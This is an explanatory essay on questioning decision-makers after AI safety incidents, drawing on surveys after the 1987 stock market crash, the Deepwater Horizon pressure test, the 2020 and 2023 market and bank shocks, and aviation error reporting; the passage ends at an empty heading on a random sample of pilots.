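# Asking decision-makers for their reasons after AI safety incidents

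## What is a post-incident survey, and what is it meant to add to an official review?

In a post-incident survey, researchers or investigators question the people whose choices helped shape a failure, soon after it happens, about what they did and what they were thinking. Investors answered such a questionnaire within days of the 1987 stock market crash, and investigators in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and spaceflight have used questionnaires or interviews for similar purposes. An incident here is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A decision-maker is anyone whose choice, or failure to choose, helped shape the incident, from a night-shift technician to a chief executive.

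After most serious incidents, a government, a regulator or the organisation involved already runs or commissions an official review, which ends in a report. Reviewers work from records and testimony, and they can usually establish who did what and when. They can often say much less about what those people believed and why they chose as they did, and a survey is meant to fill that gap.

### Surveys, interviews and reviews

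In a structured survey, researchers ask everyone in a defined group the same questions, in the same order and wording, so they can count the answers. For example, they can report how many of the forty engineers on a project distrusted a test, and whether the junior engineers distrusted it more. However, they can't ask a respondent what an answer meant.

A semi-structured interview covers fixed topics but lets the interviewer follow up freely. One well-developed form is the Critical Decision Method, which the *Critical Decision Method* page on Gary Klein's website traces to work with commanders of firefighting crews in 1988, done for the US Army Research Institute. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a set of probes for tracing how a person's reading of the situation developed during an incident, which cues mattered and how the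 person reached a decision. According to the website Global Cognition, the interviewer and participant go back over narrow slices of the episode until they find the points where understanding changed, and the interviewer asks "what if" questions only after that. The site also warns that the interview is hard to do well. Klein and his colleagues built the method to capture experts' skill for training and decision aids, so its record in that use is weak evidence of how it would work on someone who expects to be blamed.

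An official review draws on a wider range of evidence than a survey does: documents, instrument data, physical tests, expert opinion and testimony. Some reviewers want to learn enough to prevent the next incident, some have to decide who was at fault, and some reports exist mainly to meet a legal duty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual contents of AI incident reports of this last kind (timeline, system, cause and harm). Surveys and interviews are best suited to learning how to prevent incidents, because respondents have a reason to guard their answers once those answers can help to establish fault.

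### One approval, four kinds of answer

In an invented example, a company is about to launch an AI agent that handles refunds. An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking many actions in sequence, using software tools. In the last test before launch, the agent pays 6 refunds in 200 that the rules forbid. To pass, it could pay no more than one. The manager in charge opens the result at 16:02 on Tuesday, approves the launch at 16:10, and leaves the comment box empty. Over the weekend, the agent pays out thousands of forbidden refunds.

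The log records the test score, the two times and the approval. The reviewers conclude from it that the manager approved the launch despite a failed test, and that company procedure let her do so without a second signature. This is correct, but it fits several different explanations. She may have taken the failure for a fault in the test, which had raised two false alarms the month before. She may have opened the file without reading it, or she may have believed the result but feared her director more. The remedy would be a better test in the first case and a different director in the last, and a second signature might not help in either.

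What she says about all this is self-report, and it comes in four kinds that differ in how well anyone can check them.

| What she can report | Her answer | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What she did | "I approved it on Tuesday afternoon." | The approval log, almost completely |
| What she knew | "I saw that the test had failed." | The log shows that she opened the file; it cannot show what she took in |
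| What she expected | "I thought we might see a handful of bad refunds." | A forecast, risk rating or message from before the launch, if one exists |
| Why she chose as she did | "I thought the test was wrong again." | Nothing directly; past false alarms, messages and colleagues can make it more or less likely |

Answers about what people expected are especially suspect because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think they had expected it. Checking these answers requires a baseline, a record of beliefs taken before the incident, which organisations seldom have. Answers about reasons are harder still to check. Even a complete record of the two false alarms would show only that the manager had grounds to distrust the test, not whether she acted on that distrust at 16:10.

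### A real failed test

A very similar case occurred on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of BP's Macondo well was holding back oil and gas. In this negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside. If the pressure then rises, something is leaking in. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, discussed the reading with the drilling crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. They tried again on a second pipe, saw no pressure there, and accepted the well as sound even though the first pipe still read 1,400. The well blew out that night, and eleven men died.

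The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling used pressure data to reconstruct the test almost minute by minute. The report said the larger question was why the men had read the test as a pass, and that this was difficult to answer. Many of those involved had died, and Kaluza and Vidrine both declined to speak to investigators, one citing his medical condition and the other his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Their reasons are known mainly because BP's own investigators had talked to both men soon after the blowout and kept notes, which the commission's team later read.

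According to those notes, an experienced member of the Transocean crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal presses on the well below. Kaluza told BP's interviewers that if this man had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Every industry expert the commission's team consulted said no such effect exists. Reviewers with only instrument data would have found that the crew misread a clear result, but would have had to guess why.

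The notes are still weak evidence. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* states that its team made no verbatim transcripts, did not ask interviewees to check the notes, and did not try to judge who was credible where the evidence conflicted. The record of what the two supervisors said is therefore largely a paraphrase by people working for their employer. Transocean disputed the BP account. The commission's team answered that three BP witnesses agreed with one another and that it had found nothing to contradict them. That is a fair answer, but the Transocean men who took part in the conversation had died and could not give their own account.

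Two outside facts are more informative than the witnesses' agreement. The first is that about an hour after the test, before anyone on the rig had recognised the blowout, Vidrine told a BP engineer in Houston by telephone that there had been problems with the test and that the team had resolved them. This supports the view that he believed the well had passed. The second fact is that the crew had run the first test without regard to BP's permit, and the BP team had knowingly departed from the permit elsewhere. Witnesses recalled that Vidrine had insisted on testing the second pipe because the permit named it, but the National Commission's investigators doubted that this was the whole reason. They concluded that the first reading had probably worried him. Checks like these can show that an explanation is incomplete, though they cannot show directly what a person was thinking.

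### When has a review missed a reason?

It is reasonable to say that a review "missed" a reason only if the published review leaves it out and something beyond the respondent's word supports it.

Macondo doesn't meet the first condition, because the commission's investigators discuss the bladder effect at length. It is therefore not an example of a missed reason, but it does show the value of early questioning, since BP's interviewers got answers that nobody could obtain later. The refund manager might be an example. Suppose that the reviewers never mention the false alarms, that the test history confirms them, and that on Tuesday afternoon she had written to a colleague, "that test is broken again." Her reason would then meet both conditions. If she says instead that she was afraid to ask for a delay, and no message, witness or earlier episode supports her account, the reason stays unconfirmed.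 Many real reasons leave no trace, so an unconfirmed reason may still be true, and a count of missed reasons made this way is a minimum.

The best support for a respondent's stated reason is a document written before the outcome was known. Testimony from a colleague who heard the reason at the time is nearly as good. Agreement among many respondents is also evidence, but it is weaker than it appears if they have compared stories or read the same press coverage.

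The second condition is included because self-reports can be wrong in several ways. Recall error is a gap between what someone remembers and what happened, or what they thought, at the time. Rationalisation is giving a reason, often sincerely, that was made up after the act and did not cause it. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. For example, if everyone who pushed for a launch stays silent, the remaining answers make the team look more doubtful than it was. A high response rate, the number of completed answers divided by the number of eligible people asked, leaves less room for nonresponse bias.

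A reason may be missing from a published report because investigators never asked about it, or because they asked and left the answer out. Someone who has read only the final report cannot know which. The commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger began work in February 1986 and reported in June. The National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* lists transcripts of 160 staff interviews in electronic form and 12 more on paper, in addition to the hearing transcripts. If investigators never asked about a reason, a survey would produce new evidence. If they did ask, reading the interview files would be easier than running a survey, and the answers in them will usually have been given sooner after the event than any that a later researcher could collect. Witnesses may also refuse to answer investigators, as happened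 with Macondo. A voluntary survey could easily meet the same refusal unless it offered protection that the investigators could not.

### Why reviewers leave reasons out

Part of the explanation is a review's terms of reference, which set what it covers. President Obama directed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to examine the root causes of the disaster and to report within six months of its first meeting. Its investigators treated legal responsibility for the pressure test as outside their scope. Congress gave them no power to compel testimony. They wrote that this had not meaningfully hindered them, because nearly everyone cooperated, but they still recommended a standing body with that power to investigate future accidents, looking for facts rather than liability. Even a subpoenaed witness can decline to answer by invoking the Fifth Amendment.

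Legal exposure affects what investigators write down as well as what witnesses tell them. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to computer break-ins, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Companies commonly put a lawyer in charge of the response because attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal consultations confidential, can then extend to consultants the lawyer hires. These lawyers often tell forensic investigators not to make recommendations, and often limit who inside the company can see the findings. Increasingly, they ask for no final report at all. The interviews concern break-ins and mostly technical findings, so they are not direct evidence that lawyers keep people's reasons out of reports. But a note explaining why a manager discounted a warning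 would be at least as useful to a plaintiff as a list of software flaws, so lawyers are probably no more willing to have one written.

Investigators also have to decide where to stop, because any cause has causes of its own. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) argues that this choice is partly arbitrary and depends on what investigators already assume about how accidents happen. It cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's principle "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". An investigator who thinks of accidents as component failures will stop at the failed component. The same could happen with AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes activity logs, system documentation and information about tools as evidence for investigators, but these would seldom contain a manager's reasons. *What you find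 is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) also notes that earlier research had found both cognitive and political biases pulling investigations away from the ideal of identifying causes and then fixing them.

Reviewers may also rely on a few senior witnesses. At its public hearings in November 2010, the National Commission's legal team questioned company representatives, industry experts, regulators and the heads of Shell and Exxon. Outside the hearings, the Commission also talked to rig crew, cementers and shore-based engineers who came forward voluntarily. Not every review reaches people at those levels. A company representative can state the company's position, but has only second-hand knowledge of what the night crew expected. A survey of a defined group would also include the night crew, and readers could see from its response rate how many people had not answered.

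## What did investors say within days of the 1987 stock market crash?

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' share prices, fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. The US stock market had never fallen so far in a day. By that Friday, Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale University, had mailed 3,250 investors questionnaires asking what they had done and thought. Government reviewers studied the trading records over the following months, so the two methods' findings can be compared.

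The crash was easier to survey than most incidents. Thousands of people had made the decisions that mattered, private investors had little reason to expect blame, and Shiller promised anonymity. If a quick survey could not recover people's reasons under these conditions, it would probably not recover them after an accident on an oil rig.

### Being ready in time

Shiller could survey investors quickly after the crash because he had practised on two smaller falls. After prices dropped on September 11–12, 1986, he sent out a questionnaire and got a 38% response rate. After another drop on January 23, 1987, he surveyed stockbrokers. Only 8.2% answered, which he blamed partly on mailing the forms late.

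*Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, 1987) describes four mailings, all finished by October 23. Two went to pilot groups of 125 high-income investors each, who had answered an earlier survey. The third went to 2,000 wealthy individuals on a commercial mailing list, and the fourth to 1,000 investment managers picked at random from a directory.

Shiller received 991 answers. Of the 3,250 forms he sent, 227 were undeliverable, so at most 3,023 people could have replied, which gives a response rate of 32.8%. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) lists 605 individuals and 284 institutions among the respondents. That leaves about 100 answers from the 250 people in the pilot groups, or roughly 40%, which is unsurprising because these people had answered him before. The two-thirds who could have replied but didn't may have lost more money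 than the others, or just cared less about the market, and we can't tell which from the answers.

### Asking for thoughts held at the time

The form listed the price falls up to Monday's close, with a note that later prices were not yet available. Most questions had numbered answers to circle and optional space for explanations. Shiller expected people who skipped the explanations to finish within ten minutes.

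He wanted to know what people had been thinking during the crash, rather than what they made of it afterwards. Investors rated ten news stories from that Monday and the preceding week from one to seven for how important each had seemed to them personally on the day. He also asked whether the market had been overpriced a week before the crash, with the instruction "Try hard to remember what you thought then."

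The financial weekly Barron's also polled investors, but it asked for their opinions after the crash, and its ranking of causes differed. When asked who had triggered the crash, 56% of individual investors named institutional investors, 26% foreign investors and 9% individuals. Shiller noticed that people who wrote freely on his own form often seemed to be talking about other individual investors. He suspected that people call institutions important when a pollster mentions them, but otherwise imagine that investors like themselves matter. In a Gallup poll of the general public for Newsweek, which offered six possible reasons, 19% blamed over-optimistic investors. Answers like these probably reflect what people had read in the press more than why anyone sold.

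Shiller's wording was better for his purpose, but he could only ask people to set aside what they had learned since. Everyone who filled in the form knew that prices had collapsed, and he conceded that this might have affected what they remembered thinking.

### What the investors answered

No news story that broke over the weekend or on Monday proved decisive. Both groups gave their highest rating to the market's 200-point fall on Monday morning, with an average of 5.1 out of 7 from individuals and 5.9 from institutions. Institutions also gave a high rating to the rise in government bond yields (5.6). A US attack on an Iranian oil installation the same day averaged only 3.7 among individuals and 3.3 among institutions. The lack of a decisive news story is the survey's most dependable finding, because respondents only had to remember whether a story had seemed important, which takes little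 insight into their own motives.

Shiller also found a lot of fear. On the Monday, 20% of individuals and 43% of institutional investors had symptoms such as sweaty palms, a tight chest or a rapid pulse. 23% of individuals and 40% of institutional investors said they might have caught fear from other people. The average institutional investor checked prices about 35 times that day and talked to about 20 people about the market. Around a third of individuals and half of institutional investors remembered thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the few days before October 19.

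Most individuals (72%) and institutions (84%) said they had thought the market was overpriced around October 12. Of all the survey answers, this one is the most exposed to hindsight bias. Among institutions that had been increasing their holdings in the month before, 93% gave this answer, in effect claiming to have bought shares they thought too expensive. Some may well have done so; one wrote that his firm had agreed the market was overpriced but had followed the trend anyway. But a buyer who had been happy with prices on October 12 and had since persuaded himself otherwise would have given the same answer.

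Very few respondents had sold anything on the day itself. From the percentages Shiller reports, the sellers on October 19 came to about 13 individuals and 37 institutions, so what the survey can show about why people sold rests on some 50 forms. It is therefore worth checking whether the sellers differed from the people who bought that day. Among the institutions, the answers of the two groups were very similar:

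| Answer | All institutions | Bought on October 19 | Sold on October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the market overpriced around October 12 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Thought or talked about 1929 in the days before | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| May have caught fear from others | 40% | 45% | 46% |
| Price falling through a long-term trend line influenced their thinking | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Had a policy of limiting losses | 10% | 16% | 19% |
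| Abandoned long-term investing shortly before or on the day | 7% | 4% | 28% |

Sellers and buyers differ only in the last row, and that row comes close to restating the decision. An institution that had just sold in a panic might easily say it had given up on the long term. The other rows describe a mood that sellers and buyers shared.

Shiller concluded that investors had been reacting to falling prices and to one another. His figures show that people were checking prices and talking all day, so both reactions could have happened fast enough. But when he asked whether investors would have judged the market or traded substantially differently if they had heard all the same news except the price falls, only 40% of the institutions that sold said yes. That result doesn't support his explanation, though people may be poor at answering such hypothetical questions.

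Answers also depended on whether the questionnaire suggested them. About a third of respondents agreed that the trend line had influenced them, but few mentioned technical analysis (forecasting from the pattern of past prices) when they answered in their own words. More than a quarter said they had thought, on the day of the crash, that they had a pretty good idea when prices would rebound. When Shiller asked what made them think so, many individual investors wrote "intuition" or "gut feeling", and most institutions gave no explanation.

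### Portfolio insurance and ordinary caution

Much of the argument about the crash concerned portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses on a large holding of shares. Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares and does not want to end the year with less than $90 million. It follows a formula, usually run by a computer, instead of buying an insurance policy. As share prices fall, the fund sells more and more index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the whole market goes down. The gains offset part of the loss on the shares. One fund can do this without trouble, but if many do it together, their selling can push prices down further, and the formula then requires all of them to sell again.

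Only 5.5% of the institutions that answered, about 15 of them, said they used an explicit portfolio insurance scheme. About 10% of both institutions and individuals had a policy of limiting losses, such as deciding in advance to sell at a certain price. Among those who sold on October 19, close to 20% of institutions and close to 40% of individuals had such a policy, though that 40% was only about five people. Shiller took this to mean that portfolio insurance was a small and unusually visible part of a much older habit of limiting losses. He warned economists not to overrate a behaviour because its precise rules make it easy to analyse.

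Shiller expected investors to have been jumpier in October than earlier in the year, so he asked whether they would have reacted less intensely to exactly the same news of price declines on a Monday six months before. He thought many would say yes, but only about a fifth did. He then suggested that the wording might be to blame, or that a fall of 508 points was so large that people felt they would react strongly to it at any time. Both explanations are plausible, but he thought of them after seeing the answers. He deserves credit for asking a question that could contradict his expectation and for publishing the result.

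### What the official reviewers found

On November 5, 1987, President Reagan created the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened and why. The task force's report (1988) said that an unexpectedly large trade deficit had pushed up interest rates, and that a proposed tax law had brought down the shares of companies that investors had expected to be taken over. According to the report, this first decline set off mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back. Other institutions sold because they expected the insurers to sell more, and the insurers did sell more in response to the lower prices.

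The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, was more cautious. According to Shiller, it found that trading strategies involving futures were not the sole cause of the fall but had significantly accelerated and worsened it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, seemed to find the theory even less convincing. Nine days after the crash, a newspaper quoted one of its commissioners, Robert Davis, as saying that the activity had been unexceptional and had not much affected the overall market. That account was preliminary, so it deserves less weight than the two finished studies.

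These reviewers could see who had sold and how much, but they still disagreed about portfolio insurance. The records didn't show whether the funds that used it would have sold anyway. Shiller argued that many might have, since a cautious manager knows without a computer that selling shares reduces risk. Neither his form nor the one the Task Force sent to pension funds included a question about what users would have done without portfolio insurance. That question was central to the dispute, though the answers would have been partly guesswork.

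In its own surveys, the Task Force received 211 answers to general questionnaires sent to fund managers, banks, regulators, exchanges, company heads and others, and 80 answers from pension funds. It also spoke in person with hundreds of market participants. In a questionnaire due back on December 2, more than six weeks after the crash, it asked fund managers to rank fundamental, technical and psychological causes of the decline and to list what they had done to protect their portfolios. The Task Force therefore did ask about psychology, but it asked professionals to explain the market, whereas Shiller had asked people within days of the crash what had been on their own minds.

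### Did the reviewers miss a reason?

Shiller suggested that one overlooked reason was a peculiar "mind set", an increased awareness in 1987 that a crash was possible. He thought this had led investors to treat the previous week's falls as the start of a crash, and he wrote that the major studies had mentioned it only as an aside.

The idea was mentioned, though only as an aside, so it only partly meets the first condition. It has some support from documents written before the crash, which are the best kind of evidence. The issue of The Atlantic on newsstands at the time warned on its cover of a painful new economic reality, and Ravi Batra's book predicting a depression in 1990 was a best-seller. These show that the idea was in circulation, but not that it made anyone sell. The institutions that bought on October 19 had been thinking about 1929 almost as often as those that sold. The answers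 to the question about six months earlier also count against the idea, and the 1988 paper does not mention them. In that paper, Shiller did acknowledge that investors might have behaved no differently than in other years. In laboratory markets run by the economist Vernon Smith, bubbles appeared in some sessions and not in others under the same conditions.

Shiller (2017) proposed a related reason, that fear of portfolio insurance may have mattered more than the computer trading itself. The Wall Street Journal had warned on October 12 that portfolio insurance could start a self-reinforcing fall in prices, and The New York Times printed a similar warning two days before the crash. This is good evidence that investors had reason to be afraid. However, the Task Force had already described institutions selling because they expected portfolio insurers to sell, so its reviewers almost certainly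 knew about this fear, even if they gave it less weight than Shiller does.

On a strict reading, the survey produced no clear case of a reason the reviewers had missed. It was more useful for testing their explanation. The Task Force had named the proposed tax law as one of two triggers, but Shiller reported that none of his 605 individuals and only three of his 284 institutions had mentioned it. However, the tax law was not among the ten stories on his list, so respondents had to write it in under "other", and only 90 individuals and 55 institutions wrote anything there. The result makes it unlikely that most investors were worrying about the tax law, but a smaller group trading in takeover shares could still have started the decline because of it.

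### Counting people and counting money

The main objection to the survey is that Shiller gave every respondent equal weight, whether they managed a retirement account or a multi-billion-dollar fund, while the Task Force found that the selling came from surprisingly few institutions. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, nearly a tenth of the day's total of about $21 billion, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in futures. Even if three such firms had returned Shiller's form, they would have made up about 1% of the institutional answers. He acknowledged that the survey might have missed or underweighted a group responsible for the fall. He had not written to foreign investors or to the specialists who make the market on the exchange floor.

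The objection is strong if the aim is to explain the selling, but weaker if the aim is to explain why so few people bought, which also determines how far prices fall. A broad sample can help explain the lack of buying, and the finding that fear was widespread even among people who did not trade is relevant to it. But a survey that gives every respondent equal weight can't establish what caused a price fall driven by a few very large orders. To do so, Shiller would have needed to find the largest sellers in the trading records and question them separately. The same applies inside an organisation, where a few executives may have made a decision that hundreds of employees had views on.

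Repeating the survey in another country could show whether the answers were peculiar to Americans, though it could not remove this weakness. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1991) asked Japanese institutional investors to recall what they had thought and done in the crash. According to *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash: The Case of Japan*, the fall in US share prices was the main thing on their minds, and American news mattered more to them than Japanese news. Their attitudes and behaviour closely resembled those of the US institutions. This makes it less likely that the American answers were a quirk of one mailing list, though the resemblance may also have come from asking similar questions.

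### Knowing beforehand what people believed

In 1987 Shiller had to reconstruct the mood before the crash from memories and magazine covers. He and others later asked investors regularly how likely they thought a one-day crash like those of 1929 and 1987 was. getAbstract's *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* summarises an analysis of the answers by William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Shiller. Investors rate such crashes as far more likely than they have been historically, and the press seems to influence them strongly. A researcher can use a running series like this to check whether fear was already unusually high before the next crash, but not to find out what any particular seller had believed.

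A survey of investors at Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers, came closer to doing that. Since 2017 Vanguard had been asking clients every two months what they expected of the stock market and the economy. The economists who designed the survey with Vanguard had planned from the start to send an extra round at short notice if the market crashed. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2020) reports how this worked during the COVID-19 pandemic. A regular round went out on February 11, 2020, almost exactly at the market's peak. The extra round went out at six in the evening on March 11, after trading had closed, when prices were down by about a fifth. The next regular round followed on April 16, after a partial recovery.

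The March round brought 1,862 responses, 484 of them from people who had also answered in February. The April round brought 2,414, including 670 from February respondents. The repeat respondents' February answers provided a baseline, so they didn't have to recall their earlier views. Across all respondents, the average expected return over the next year fell from 6.4% in February to 1.3% in March, and the average estimated chance that the market would lose more than 30% in a year rose from 4.5% to about 8%. Expectations for the next ten years hardly changed.

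Most investors became gloomier, but 63% of those who had already expected a loss in February became more hopeful in March. Averages hid this difference, and investors might easily have misremembered it later. The percentages imply that the group who had expected a loss contained only about 30 people. Giglio and colleagues suggest that these investors had seen a fall coming and that many now thought prices had dropped far enough. They would have looked like ordinary optimists to a researcher who questioned them only in March.

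Vanguard could also compare clients' answers with what they did in their accounts. On average, the third of investors who had been most optimistic in February reduced the share of their portfolios held in stocks by 1.05% in February and March, and the most pessimistic third reduced it by 0.63%. These changes are small mainly because about 70% of investors did not adjust their portfolios. Shiller could not check answers this way in 1987 because he had only people's own reports of what they had bought and sold.

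The design has drawbacks. Response rates averaged about 4% among people Vanguard had not contacted before and a little over 10% among those who had already answered, far below Shiller's 32.8%. Vanguard's clients are also a selected group, and a typical respondent was about 60 years old with $225,000 invested there. More importantly for finding out why people acted, Giglio and colleagues asked investors what they expected but not why they traded. An investor who became pessimistic and then sold probably sold at least partly because of the pessimism, but the researchers inferred this from the pattern.

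*Overconfidence, financial literacy, and panic selling* uses a much later survey about the same crash. In November and December 2023, clients of the Japanese broker Rakuten Securities reported whether they had sold in March 2020. By then they had had more than three and a half years to see how their choice turned out. VoxChina's *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* reports that investors tend to remember their past experiences more favourably when markets rise, which is a reason to be wary of such answers, at least where they go beyond whether someone sold.

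### The bank runs of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers quickly withdrew more than $40 billion. Pollsters surveyed the public within about a week. Morning Consult (2023) surveyed 2,179 US adults on March 16–17 and found that 10% said they had moved all their money elsewhere as a direct result of the recent bank failures, while another 6% had moved some. In Ipsos' *Banking Behaviors Poll* (2023), conducted on March 17–19, 10% of 1,020 adults said they had withdrawn more cash than normal in the past week.

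These figures are hard to interpret without account records. Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues (*Keep calm and bank on*, 2023) surveyed 6,327 people starting on April 28 and found that fewer than half knew what SVB was, even after weeks of news coverage. It would be surprising if one adult in six had already moved money because of SVB's failure and a similar one, though some may have reacted to the headlines and forgotten the bank's name.

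Sandri and colleagues mainly wanted to know what depositors might do next. They asked people how likely they were to withdraw money for fear that their bank would fail, told a randomly chosen group about the SVB run, and then asked again. People who heard about the run became more likely to say they would withdraw. Random assignment let the researchers show that the information caused the change without relying on people's accounts of their own reasons. But they recorded only what members of the general public said they would do, about seven weeks after the run.

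The people who had withdrawn their money from the bank were a different group. In May 2026 the FDIC (2026), the US agency that insures bank deposits, published a day-by-day study of withdrawals at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in spring 2023. Banking Dive reported that customers whose deposits were fully insured, up to $250,000, generally kept their money in the banks, while the largest depositors were the most likely to leave. A random sample of US adults would include hardly any of these large depositors. None of the three surveys sought them out, so the objection to Shiller's survey applies even more strongly here. The transaction records show which customers left and when, and a researcher who wanted their reasons would have had to start from those records.

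## What has aviation learned by asking pilots?

Researchers have been asking pilots about their mistakes since the 1940s, and they can sometimes check the answers against a logbook or a flight recorder. Shiller had no comparable records for the investors he surveyed in 1987. But pilots have more reason to keep quiet than most of those investors did, because they can lose their licence for admitting a mistake.

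### How "pilot error" became a design problem

In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked on psychology at the US military's Aero Medical Laboratory, completed two studies of pilots' errors. One covered 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, collected through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). The other, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments and signals.

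For the second study, Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail one instrument error that they had made or watched someone else make. They and their colleagues interviewed fifty pilots individually and recorded every word on magnetic wire. Each pilot got the questions a day or so in advance, and the interviewers spoke only when an account needed more detail. They interviewed another fifty pilots in small groups and distributed a printed form. All the accounts were anonymous. Pilots returned 524 forms, but only 187 described an instrument error. A larger share of the answers about controls had been usable. Fitts and Jones could not tell whether pilots made fewer mistakes with instruments or just noticed and remembered fewer of them.

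The most common mistake was to misread the altimeter, the instrument that shows height, by exactly 1,000 feet. Thirty-six pilots described it. The altimeter of the time had three pointers on one small dial, and a pilot had to combine their readings to get the height. Most who misread it thought they were higher than they were. In one account, the pilot of a B-29 bomber practising night landings flew into the ground short of the runway, bounced, and kept flying.

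When dozens of pilots make the same mistake on the same dial, the dial is a more likely explanation than carelessness, since a careless pilot might misread any instrument by any amount. Inexperience didn't explain the errors either, since 125 of the 270 involved a first pilot and only 48 a cadet. Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could prevent most of these errors.

They had expected that conclusion. They state in their report that they had based the study on the assumption that many so-called pilot errors were really due to the design of the instruments. They had also collected only errors, so they could not work out how often pilots misread one dial compared with another. A colleague, Walter Grether, chose the altimeter on the basis of the pilots' accounts and, in a separate study, tested how well pilots read it and several alternative dials. This was a better way to find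 out whether the design was to blame.

Fitts and Jones asked pilots what went wrong, then worked out the causes themselves. This method suited their subject, because a pilot can accurately describe misreading a dial without knowing why the dial was confusing. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) describes a later study that adapted their questions to driving and computer use. Their categories for control errors fit the new settings better than their categories for instrument errors.

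### The critical incident technique

A more general method for collecting such accounts grew out of the US Army Air Forces' wartime psychology programme, which selected and classified aircrew. Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, set it out in five steps:

1. Agree on the aim of the activity. For a landing, it might be to bring the aircraft down safely on the right runway.
2. Decide which incidents count, who may report them, and how much the person's action must have helped or hindered the aim.
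3. Collect accounts of particular incidents by interview, questionnaire or written record. Each should cover what led up to the incident, what the person did and what happened as a result.
4. Sort the accounts into categories that are detailed enough for the intended use.
5. Interpret the results and report their limits, including whose incidents are missing.

The third step matters most for a post-incident survey. A pilot asked about the last time he misread an altimeter has to describe an event that someone else may be able to check, rather than give an opinion on whether altimeters are hard to read. People still choose which events to describe and tend to choose recent or dramatic ones, so the number of accounts of a type of event is a poor guide to how often it happens. The technique also produces reasons only if the interviewer asks for them, as in Klein's Critical Decision Method, a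 later extension.

### Reports in exchange for limited protection

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

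The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run the system because people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the agency that could penalise them.

Anyone involved in aviation can send a report to ASRS, which received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, pilots in general aviation (mostly private flying) sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent between 230 and 270 per group. NASA puts the usual volume at more than 10,000 a month, up from about 7,900 a month in 2017, and the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million.

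The FAA does not use qualifying reports to discipline anyone, and NASA does not hand them over for that purpose. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still waive the reporter's penalty. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists some of the conditions for this waiver. The person must have reported the event within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it, and have no other FAA violation in the preceding five years. The waiver applies only to inadvertent violations, so pilots who knowingly broke a rule have less reason to report it, although they could say the most about why people decide to break rules.

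NASA receives reports in confidence, and an analyst removes names, companies and anything else that could identify the reporter before a report enters the public database. Before publication, an analyst can also phone the reporter. In a structured callback, the analyst asks the same questions of everyone who has reported a particular kind of event.

Callbacks are probably the most useful part of the system for learning about people's reasons. The reporter has usually written about the event within days, and the caller knows the work and has no power to punish. But callbacks take staff time. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing included contacting the reporter. The system's director said that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

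A single ASRS report can reveal a hazard, and NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts about possible hazards. But the reports can't show how often anything happens, because people choose whether to report and their choices change with the news. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of 2006, when reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky. The increase may reflect greater awareness of the mistake rather than pilots making it more often.

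### A random sample of pilots

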